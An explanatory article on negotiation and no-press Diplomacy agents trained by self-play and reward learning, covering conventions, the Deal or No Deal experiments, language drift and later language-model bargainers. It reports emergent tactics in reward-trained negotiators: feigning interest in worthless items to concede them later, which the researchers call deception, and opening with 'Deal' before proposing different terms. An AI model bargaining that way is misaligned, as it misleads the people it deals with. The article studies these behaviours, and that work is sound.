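# Negotiation and Diplomacy agents that departed from human norms, and the attempt to hold them to human play

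## Self-play, conventions and the two games

Negotiation agents are computer programs that bargain with people or with each other. Researchers often study them through games, because a game attaches a score to every outcome. Deal or No Deal, a short bargaining task released by Facebook's AI laboratory in 2017, has two players chat and divide a handful of objects. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of alliance and betrayal, set in Europe before the First World War. In both games, agents that learned by playing against other programs became strong against programs but did worse with people than their training scores suggested. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built Cicero, a Diplomacy agent designed with a penalty for departing from human play.

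### How an agent gets its policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, in one position, a Diplomacy player's policy might be to move an army from Munich to Tyrolia with 70% probability and keep it in Munich with 30% probability.

Reward is the number that an agent's designers assign to an outcome. In Deal or No Deal, it is the total value of the objects a player ends up with, at most 10 points. Reinforcement learning changes a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more likely. If a bargaining agent earns more points in conversations where it asks for the book than in those where it doesn't, training makes it more likely to ask for the book again.

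Human opponents are slow and expensive, so designers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself or closely related agents. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, put one neural network in all seven seats and updated it on the results from every seat.

An imitation policy is a model trained only to predict what people did in recorded games, using a method also called behavioural cloning. Paquette and colleagues also built one, from a collection of more than 150,000 human games. Given the position and the human player's orders for the units it had already dealt with, it picked the player's next order 61.3% of the time. This training doesn't reward winning, so the model reproduces people's mistakes along with their good moves.

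An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Where everybody drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left alone gains nothing and risks a crash. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition as

$$V_i(\pi) \geq V_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$. Here $V_i$ is player $i$'s average reward, $\pi$ is the whole set of policies, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else, which stay as they were.

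### Why self-play is safe in chess and poker

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play works so well in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Sound self-play methods converge to an equilibrium, and in a balanced game (one that favours neither side) an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

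Suppose both players use equilibrium policies and each averages zero. If the opponent switches to any other policy, the opponent's average cannot rise above zero, by the definition of equilibrium. The two averages must still add up to zero, so the first player's cannot fall below it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to throw each shape a third of the time, and an opponent who always throws rock will win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third. This guarantee holds against any opponent, which is why programs could master chess and Go without seeing human games.

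The guarantee is only that the player will not lose on average. The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors gains no advantage over an opponent who always throws rock, even though throwing paper would win every time. The guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium, which training can only approximate in a large game. Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 agent, DORA, learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with no human data. It beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a statistical correction for chance, but a second agent trained purely to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it.

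Those limits only weaken the guarantee. It fails altogether once players can gain by cooperating, because the argument for it assumes that the two players' averages add up to zero. Without that, an opponent can change strategy, gain nothing, and still leave the first player much worse off, since both may lose by the change. Adding players also removes the guarantee, even if the game as a whole stays zero-sum. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) classes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game, but two of the seven can gain together at the expense of the other five, so the sum of those two players' payoffs is not fixed. Self-play can still work with more than two players, and it has produced very strong agents for six-player poker. But poker is fiercely adversarial, and its players have little use for partners.

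### Two allies, two plans

The smallest example of the problem has two allies and two plans, X and Y. The allies choose at the same time and cannot talk. If they choose the same plan, it works and each earns 1. Otherwise, each earns 0.

| | Second ally chooses X | Second ally chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First ally chooses X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First ally chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both allies choosing X is an equilibrium, since either would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0 by switching alone. Both choosing Y is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the same payoffs.

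When an agent trains on this game by self-play, the move it learns depends on where it happens to start. If its copies choose X with probability $p$ early in training, then against such a partner X scores $p$ on average and Y scores $1 - p$. If $p$ starts at 0.48, Y scores slightly higher, so training makes Y more common, which raises Y's average score further, until the agent chooses Y every time. If $p$ had started at 0.52, the agent would have ended up always choosing X.

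The finished Y-agent earns a perfect 1 in every training game but 0 among people who all choose X. Its designers could not have predicted this from the training record, because an X-agent would have produced the same one. Longer training would only have fixed Y more firmly, since training gave the agent no information about which option people choose. The example is more extreme than most real interactions, where a partner may notice the mismatch and adapt, but an agent that joins a large group with settled habits cannot count on the group to change.

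Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point in their 2022 paper, using language as the example. Even with infinite computing power, an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English, so it would cooperate poorly with an English speaker. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, agents trained by self-play did develop conventions that fit poorly with human play.

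The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such situations in 1969, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and do not care whether they meet at Luigi's or at Fabio's, a problem with the same structure as the X and Y game. Roughly, a group has a convention when everyone conforms to some pattern of behaviour, expects the others to conform, and wants everyone to conform provided that nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative pattern that they would have wanted to follow on the same condition. Lewis also requires all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone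 knows it, and so on.

A convention is arbitrary because a different pattern would have worked as well. Self-play fails for the same reason, since reward alone cannot select between two patterns that score equally. *Convention for One* argues, against most earlier accounts, that a single person can have conventions. It gives the example of a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night so that in the morning she will know she has taken her pill. The code works because she both writes and reads it, whereas a visitor who saw the bottle would learn nothing. Copies of one program can settle on private codes in much the same way.

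Bicchieri explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that following a convention serves a person's immediate interest because everyone wants to match everyone else. Following a norm, such as keeping one's word to an ally, often means giving up an advantage. People do it because others follow the norm and expect them to follow it too, often under threat of retaliation.

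### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the bargaining task. Two players see the same pool of 5 to 7 items (books, hats and balls), and each has a private list of what each item is worth to them. For each player, the values of the whole pool add up to 10. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

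Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. To Ann the book is worth 6, each hat 2 and each ball nothing. To Ben the book is worth 4, each hat nothing and each ball 2. The hats should go to Ann and the balls to Ben, so the real contest is over the book. If Ann gets it, she scores 10 and Ben scores 6. If Ben gets it, Ann scores 4 and he scores 10. Lewis and colleagues would call both deals Pareto optimal, meaning that no other split raises one player's score without lowering the other's. But neither player can see the other's values, so Ben may well pretend to want the hats so that he can later give them up in exchange for something.

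The players take turns sending messages in ordinary English until one marks the deal as done. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the two entries conflict, both players score zero. After ten turns they may also walk away without a deal, which also scores zero for both. The task therefore contains a coordination game as well as a contest, because the players must finish with the same division in mind and reach it in a language they both use. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people recruited online. The pairs agreed in 80.1% of them, and the average score was 6.0.

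### Diplomacy

Diplomacy has the same structure on a much larger scale. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current edition of Allan Calhamer's game, seven players each take one great power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it controls. The random draw for powers at the start is the only element of chance.

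Before each turn the players negotiate, in private if they like. They may say anything, and their promises are not binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can carry an army across the water. All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support to push another out of a province. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's, and two units beat one. Players may support each other's units as well as their own. This is why Gray and colleagues call cooperation almost essential to victory, although only one player can win.

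A support order must match the move that the other unit actually makes. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich in its move to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support is wasted and does not count towards defence either. Allies therefore face a coordination problem like the X and Y game. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the DORA paper that two allies who attack a third player must settle which of them attacks and which supports, or which region to strike, and each choice may be a stable equilibrium. They have far more than two plans to choose from, since a unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player with many units often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations in a turn.

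In the standard game, which players call press, allies can settle this by sending messages. In no-press Diplomacy, they can signal only through their moves. Paquette and colleagues list some of the signals players have developed. A support order for a foreign unit can propose an alliance, and an order to convoy a unit to Switzerland can propose a draw. No unit may enter Switzerland, and nothing in the rules connects it with draws. The signal works because other players read it as a draw proposal, which makes it a convention in Lewis's sense.

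Experienced players often gang up on a leader to stop anyone reaching 18 centres, and many games end in a draw. The rulebook lets the survivors share a draw equally. Researchers more often use sum-of-squares scoring, which gives player $i$, with $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the players. Suppose four survivors agree to a draw with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, which add up to 324, so the scores are 44.4%, 30.9%, 19.8% and 4.9%. Equal sharing would have given each of them 25%. Squaring favours the large powers: the player with 8 centres scores four times as much as the player with 4. An outright winner takes the whole 100%.

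The seven scores in any game add up to 1, so seven equally good players who take turns at the different powers will each average 1/7, or 14.3%. They need to take turns because the powers are unequal. In Paquette and colleagues' collection of human games, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%. Researchers commonly compare two agents by playing one copy of the first against six copies of the second, so an average of 14.3% for the first indicates equal play. The result applies only to those opponents, because the same agent can score well above or well below 14.3% depending on whom it plays.

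## What reward training did to the Deal or No Deal negotiators

An agent's score in Deal or No Deal also depends on whom it plays. The strongest negotiator that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against a program like the one it had practised with, but 4.6 against people. An imitation policy with no reward training averaged 4.7 against people.

### How the agents learned to bargain

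Lewis and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human players. Their 5,808 human dialogues covered 2,236 scenarios, each a particular set of items and values, and they kept 252 of the scenarios for testing. They turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example contains the number and value of each kind of item, the conversation, and the final division of the items. A recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, learned to predict each word from the words before it and the player's own values. Another part of the network learned to predict the final division from the whole conversation.

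The network bargained by drawing words from its own predictions until it produced a marker that ended its turn, then read the reply and continued. Its English was fluent, but it bargained poorly because it compromised too readily. It also repeated its training data: when it talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages matched a message in that data.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues made two copies of the imitation policy and froze one of them, so that it went on answering as it had learned to from the human data. The other copy bargained with it and learned from the results. After each conversation the learner received its score $r$, which was zero if there was no deal, and every word $x_t$ that it had produced got a share of the credit:

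$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the dialogue, $\mu$ is the running average of the learner's scores, and $\gamma$, set at 0.95, gives more of the credit to words near the end. If the learner has averaged 5 points and closes a deal worth 8, its last word gets a credit of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets $3 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 1.1. Training then makes each of those words more likely in the same context, in proportion to its credit. If the conversation had ended without a deal, the last word would have got −5 and become less likely. The learner trained on 4,086 simulated conversations. The partner's score does not appear in the formula, so training rewarded the learner for serving the partner's interests only when the partner might otherwise refuse the deal.

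Lewis and colleagues also had some agents plan ahead using a method they call rollouts. Before each turn, the program draws 10 candidate messages from its network. It simulates 5 continuations of each to the end of the conversation, with the same network writing both sides, and averages the points it would earn. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts require no further training, but they depend on the same assumption as the reward training, that the other person will respond roughly as the network predicts.

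### Scores against the imitation policy and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on the scenarios they had kept back. The averages below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Average against imitation policy | Agreed | Average against people | People's average | Points per deal with people | Agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
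| Reward training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

An agent's average is its points per deal multiplied by the share of negotiations that end in a deal. For the agent with both reward training and rollouts, and for the imitation policy, that gives

$$8.0 \times 0.572 \approx 4.6 \qquad\qquad 6.2 \times 0.765 \approx 4.7$$

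Hard bargaining worked very well against the frozen policy, but with people it did slightly worse than imitation. At 8.0 points per deal, the stronger bargainer needed people to agree about 59% of the time to match the imitation policy, and they agreed slightly less often than that. Against the frozen policy it earned 8.8 points per deal, so it needed 61% agreement to match the imitation policy's 5.4, and it reached agreement 94.4% of the time.

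In negotiations with people, the agent trained with reward but without rollouts scored 4.3, below the imitation agent's 4.7, and its deals were worth barely more. Lewis and colleagues write that their reward-trained agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with humans, but for this agent that is true only if failed negotiations are left out. The agent that used rollouts without reward training did best with people.

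Facebook said in its announcement of the work that the agent with both methods matched human negotiators, since it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. It scored slightly more than the people it bargained with, 4.6 to 4.2, but two people bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 each. The agent kept level with its partners partly by lowering their scores, since people averaged 5.8 when they bargained with the imitation policy. The agent had trouble reaching deals, but 82.4% of those it closed were Pareto optimal, compared with 76.9% between two people.

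### The tactics

In one published dialogue, the agent with both methods negotiates with a human partner over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items are worth nothing to it. For the partner, each book is worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent opens by offering the ball in return for everything else. The partner refuses because the ball is too little. The agent then asks for just the hats, the partner accepts, and the agent scores 10 to the partner's 6. Because the agent had first asked for the books, which were worthless to it, it could concede them without losing any points.

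Lewis and colleagues call this deception and stress that nobody had programmed it. "Deception" may be too strong a word for this dialogue, because the agent asked for the books but never stated what they were worth. A program that sends whichever message earned the most in simulated conversations can open with a large demand without modeling what its partner believes. It will do so if simulated partners tend to make better offers in response to large demands than to small ones.

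The agents also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation policy than on people. Conversations between people and the agent that used both methods averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation policy.

People were also frustrated when the agent began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed a different division. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the human dialogues, where messages that open this way usually come at the end and the other player rarely reopens the bargaining. A simulated partner would therefore accept the new terms. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, later found this habit only in agents that used rollouts.

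### Why people refused and the frozen partner did not

About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, and a network that imitates them learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two books, a hat and three balls. For the imitation policy, the hat is worth 7, each ball 1 and the books nothing. A reward-trained agent asks for the hat, the balls and a book. The imitation policy offers the balls and one book. The agent answers that it will take the balls and the hat, and the imitation policy replies "deal". The imitation policy gets only the two books and scores zero, so refusing could not have lowered its score.

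In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran an independent test with people in the same game. Their reward stage used neither rollouts nor further imitation training. Their word-by-word agent, trained to maximise its own points, reached a deal with people only 33% of the time. A second version, which chose among broad moves such as proposing a division or agreeing and left the wording to a separate component, reached a deal 38% of the time. The corresponding imitation policies reached deals 70% and 67% of the time, and pairs of people 78%. The researchers observed that their imitation policy often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people became annoyed with a partner that would not compromise at all.

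The researchers had set the reward for a failed negotiation at −1, lower than any deal could score, but this did not prevent the problem. An agent learns little from a penalty for failure if its practice partner nearly always gives in. When they instead rewarded the word-by-word agent for equal outcomes, it reached deals with people 79% of the time and averaged 5.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the agent trained to maximise its own points.

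Economists have studied costly refusal in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would take it. In experiments with people, offers of 40% to 50% are common, as *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) notes. Chawla and colleagues use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed to describe such behaviour:

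$$U = m - a\,(t - m) \;\text{ if } t > m, \qquad U = m - b\,(m - t) \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $U$ is what the outcome is worth to a player who gets $m$ while the other player gets $t$. The number $a$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and $b$ how much they dislike being ahead. A player with $a = 0.75$ who is offered \$2 out of \$10 would refuse, because accepting is worth $2 - 0.75 \times 6 = -2.5$ to them and refusing is worth zero. They would accept \$4, which is worth $4 - 0.75 \times 2 = 2.5$, and refuse anything below \$3.

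The comparison with Deal or No Deal is only approximate. Players in the ultimatum game know exactly how unequal an offer is, but players in Deal or No Deal can't see each other's values. So people had to judge their partner by its behavior, such as whether it ever compromised.

Chawla and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the practice partner. They trained two agents to earn points for themselves, the first against the usual frozen imitation policy and the second against a frozen copy of the first, which rarely compromised. If a training conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides scored zero. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent. The first agent failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of conversations and the second in 9.7%. People averaged 4.70 points against the first and 6.18 against the second. The agents' own averages, 5.58 and 5.90, did not differ significantly.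 Practice with a partner that rarely compromised had taught the second agent to make concessions, even though its reward ignored the other player's points.

Chawla and colleagues also trained agents directly on the Fehr–Schmidt formula, with $a$ and $b$ both set to 0.75. These agents failed in only 5% to 6% of conversations, whichever partner they had practised with. Failure rates in all these experiments depend heavily on the setting. Chawla and colleagues' standard agent failed in 19.8% of conversations, about as often as pairs of people had in 2017. The useful comparisons are therefore between agents that faced the same pool of people.

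### Other explanations for the failed deals

Negotiations could fail even when both players believed they had agreed, because their final entries had to match. Saying "deal" while changing the terms can cause this mistake, and it may explain some of the failures of the agents with rollouts. The agent with both methods failed to reach agreement with people 42.8% of the time, but the imitation policy also failed 23.5% of the time, so only about 19 percentage points need a special explanation. Confusion over the word "deal" is unlikely to account for all of the extra failures, because He and colleagues' agents failed even more often and did not use rollouts, the only setting in which Yarats and Lewis found that habit.

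People who refused deals lost points but perhaps not much money. Lewis and colleagues paid \$0.15 for each human dialogue they collected, plus \$0.05 for a maximal score, so a player who refused a 6-point deal lost no money. Chawla and colleagues' participants had more reason to care, because their chance of a bonus depended partly on performance. They still failed to reach a deal with the standard agent about twice as often as with the one that had practised against a stubborn partner. But the stakes were still small, and people might accept harsher terms if a refusal cost them a week's wages.

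Lewis and colleagues had also told people that they were negotiating with another person, and few seemed to suspect otherwise. The results therefore show how people treat an uncompromising negotiator they believe is human. People who knew that the demands came from a program might not take them as an insult and might accept the points on offer, or they might feel freer to refuse because no other person would lose by it.

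### How the agents' words left English

The agents in these tests bargained stubbornly in ordinary English. When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn at once instead of freezing one of them, the agents' messages diverged from human language.

The reward depends on who gets which items, and words affect it only through that division. If one agent starts to use "ball" for a hat and the other learns to read it that way, they can reach the same deals and earn the same points. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses this in a very small game. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, whatever the message was.

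Let $p$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message an English speaker would send, and $q$ the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if both reverse it, so the average reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose $p$ starts at 0.3 and $q$ at 0.6. The executor mostly follows English, but the instructor mostly sends the wrong message, so the executor can earn more by doing the opposite of what it reads. Training therefore lowers $q$. It also raises $p$, but only half as fast at first. Once $q$ drops below one half, the instructor also earns more by reversing its messages, and both probabilities fall to zero. The pair then scores perfectly, with "push red" meaning "push blue". Jacob and colleagues prove that both probabilities fall to zero whenever $p + q$ starts below 1. The X and Y game has the same structure,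 but with two plans instead of two ways of using words.

Lewis and colleagues limited the drift from human language in two ways. They kept the learner's partner frozen, with the meanings it had learned from human dialogues, so a learner that used words differently would not reliably get the right response. They also gave the learner one imitation update on the human data after every four reward updates. They measured the remaining drift by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gives to the words people actually wrote. Lower perplexity means more human-like predictions. On the test dialogues, perplexity was 5.47 for the imitation policy and 5.86 after reward training, or average probabilities of about 18% and 17%. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small change may partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than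 worse English.

Another measurement shows that keeping an agent's language human does not make it bargain as people do. The researchers used each agent to rank 2,083 different messages that people had written as possible next messages at points in the test dialogues. The message the person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitation policy, 518th after reward training, and 844th when rollouts were added to the imitation policy. Rollouts leave the network unchanged, so they cannot alter its English, but they shifted its choice of message well away from what people would have said.

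### The story that Facebook shut the bots down

At the end of July 2017, several news outlets reported that Facebook had hurriedly shut down its chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of this coverage on 1 August and rejected its claims. The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

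Facebook had announced the research on 14 June, according to *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017). In its post, Facebook explained that the researchers had frozen one of the agents because updating both led them away from human language. The researchers had dealt with this technical problem and described it more than six weeks before headlines presented it as an emergency.

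Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, responded on Facebook, in a post quoted by Business Standard, that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. If it were, he added, every AI researcher who stops a job on a machine would be shutting down AI. Kahn (2026) spoke to Batra again for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, when similar headlines appeared about a social network for AI agents. Kahn reports that the research continued, and that the team had changed the set-up because it wanted agents that could negotiate with people.

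Kahn's example of the drifted language is "i i can i i i everything else", which he translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. He says the bots drifted because a private code was the most efficient way to negotiate. That may be true, but the two-button game shows that drift can happen even when the new code works only as well as the old one, if training happens to start on the side that leads to the new code.

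### Later remedies for drift

Yarats and Lewis tried to separate what an agent says from how it says it. For each set of items, their network learned to sort messages into 50 codes according to their effect on the rest of the conversation. One part of the network chose a code and another turned it into English. Reward training changed only the part that chose the code, so it could alter the agent's decisions but not its command of English.

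This also reduced the repetition. The new agent sent the same message twice in 1% of its dialogues, while an agent trained with the 2017 mixture of reward and imitation did so in 12%. In a test of 1,415 dialogues with people, the new agent averaged 6.26 points after reward training, compared with 6.01 for a word-by-word agent and 6.64 for people. Yarats and Lewis do not give agreement rates for these dialogues, so it is unclear whether people refused the new agent less often.

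Jacob and colleagues found that giving an agent more than one task can help prevent drift. In their small game, they added a second instructor that needed blue for a triangle and red for a square, and both instructors used the same executor. They proved that if the two instructors start out alike and the executor initially follows English more often than not, the executor never drifts. At first the instructors send the same messages but need opposite buttons, so their influences on the executor cancel out. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to use the words as the executor already understands them. After that, both get more reward when the executor follows English.

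They then tried the idea in a strategy game, where an instructor writes commands such as "create spearman" and an executor controls the army. Reward training raised the win rate against rule-based opponents from 30.3% to 65.7%, but some words changed meaning. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more, and training encouraged the mistake. Training on several versions of the game, each with different unit strengths, raised the win rate to 76.5% and cut this kind of mismatch by about a third. Because some drift remained, the proof for the small game does not fully carry over.

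### Language models that bargain

The agents of 2017 learned their English from a few thousand short dialogues, while large language models start with far more knowledge of how people use words. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested whether that knowledge makes them safer to train by self-play, using GPT-3.5 in a slightly modified version of Deal or No Deal. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations that scored above average. In their main experiments, they used no human dialogues from the game and updated both copies.

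The model's average score against a copy of itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8. With people it rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Liao and colleagues collected 1,175 dialogues with people across this version of the game and a fully cooperative one. They paid participants \$0.20 per point, so anyone who refused a deal gave up money. People could still bargain with the model in English, though its conversations became shorter and its vocabulary smaller. The share of messages that misstated the model's own values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

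These results contradict the 2017 findings less than they may seem to. GPT-3.5 played very poorly at first, often inventing items or breaking the rules, and most of its improvement came from finishing games properly. In games with people that ended in a deal, later rounds of training did not raise its scores. The trained model reached agreement with its own copy 96.4% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than with people. Liao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to human error, since some people did not read long messages in full.

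They also suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt too closely to its copy. One of their smaller experiments supports this. They trained the model on negotiations written by GPT-4, then ran three rounds of self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its average score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6. This drop was hardly visible in its average against its own copy, which went only from 5.8 to 5.6.

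More recent systems often train against another model, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators did. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains Qwen3 models to imitate artificial negotiations, then by reward against a fixed opponent, a leading commercial-grade model. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model against another model in Deal or No Deal. In its version, a deal closes only when one side formally accepts the other's proposal, which rules out failures from mismatched entries. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer with 30 billion parameters, compares it with models of up to a trillion, and concludes that reward training mattered far more than size. It also tests the buyer against stronger sellers than those in training and against sellers instructed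 to be difficult, a wider range of opponents than the single frozen partner of 2017.

Practice against models may still leave an agent unprepared for refusal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Agreeing so often was sensible in this setting, where ideal bargainers would always have agreed, and the models' main fault was taking 2.98 rounds on average when ideal bargainers needed 1.25. But an agent that practises with such partners will rarely see a negotiation fail, so it will have little chance to learn which demands people would reject.

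*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) finds that some language models achieve overall gains from trade similar to those of human negotiators but trade differently, and that people appeared to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The study recommends that designers examine how an agent bargains and whether its conduct fits what its human counterpart expects, as well as how much it earns. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tries to build human expectations into models by prompting and training them with a measure of human preferences.

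People do not always refuse deals with programs. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language-model agents as part of a course, and reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions in one exercise and 92.7% of 55 sessions in another. The first exercise used both a basic agent and a more elaborate one, and the second used only the elaborate one. Neither isolated the effect of reward training. Liao and colleagues tested the same model with people before and after training, so their experiment is more informative about that effect.

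Language drift has also reappeared outside bargaining. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting prose includes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Each training run drifts in its own way, as one would expect if many codes work equally well. The paper proves that reward training alone puts no limit on the drift, whereas training on human-style examples keeps it within a fixed bound. It also proves that a tighter bound lowers the highest average reward a model can reach.

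## How self-play Diplomacy bots settled on conventions people do not share

Players of no-press Diplomacy exchange no messages, so their language cannot drift from English, but they still have to interpret one another's orders. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams trained bots for the game by self-play. DipNet and a group of agents from DeepMind started with policies that imitated human play. DORA used no human games, and it is the clearest evidence that self-play can produce a bot that plays well with copies of itself but badly with players it did not train with.

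### Cooperation before and after self-play

Paquette and colleagues trained a network, DipNet, to imitate human games, then trained a second version by self-play for about 20,000 updates. Half of the second version's reward came from supply centres, with one point for each centre gained and minus one for each lost. The other half came at the end of the game, with 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, a share of 34 points proportional to the centres held. Neither half rewarded helping another player, so supporting a foreign unit increased the bot's reward only if it eventually brought in centres.

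Self-play changed DipNet's strength very little. One self-play agent among six imitation agents won 14.0% of 1,000 games outright, and one imitation agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%. But in a tournament with mixed seats, the imitation agent rated slightly higher, and the researchers found no significant difference.

The two versions cooperated differently. Paquette and colleagues measured the share of all support orders that went to another power's unit, and the share of those foreign supports that were decisive, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. Each version played 1,000 games with copies of itself in every seat. The last column below is the product of the two shares.

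| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of these that were decisive | Decisive foreign supports per 10,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 113 |
| People, with press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 340 |
| Imitation agent | 7.4% | 10.2% | 75 |
| Self-play agent | 9.1% | 5.3% | 48 |

People who could send messages supported each other about as often as people who could not, but their support was decisive three times as often. After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often than before, but its decisive supports fell by about a third. Paquette and colleagues conclude that coordination deteriorates during self-play. They compare the result with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always does better in the short run by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Simple reward training usually fails to find the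 cooperative solution to that game.

The figures are weaker evidence of a departure from human conventions. Each of the self-play agent's two ratios was slightly closer than the imitation agent's to the ratio for people playing without press. A support that changes nothing on the board may still be useful, because people also give support to propose an alliance. Copies of one agent also filled every seat, so the ratios measure how the copies worked together, which could differ a good deal from how they would work with people.

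*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) used a different test, which checked whether the supported unit did what the support order assumed. An agent trained with DipNet's self-play method gave foreign support less often, as a share of all its orders, but its support succeeded more often by this test. The two results are compatible, because copies of an agent may predict each other's moves well and still give support that makes no difference.

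Anthony and colleagues also counted how often two powers within reach of each other stayed at peace for a turn. Self-play made peace rarer and, with DipNet's training method, made peace in one turn a weaker predictor of peace in the next.

### Human moves as candidates

Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind also started their agents as imitation policies. To improve a policy, their program draws candidate moves for one player and tests each against the same sample of moves by the other six. A value network, trained to predict a game's result from a position, scores the resulting positions, and the program picks the candidate with the highest average score. The policy then learns to predict these picks, and the cycle repeats with the improved policy.

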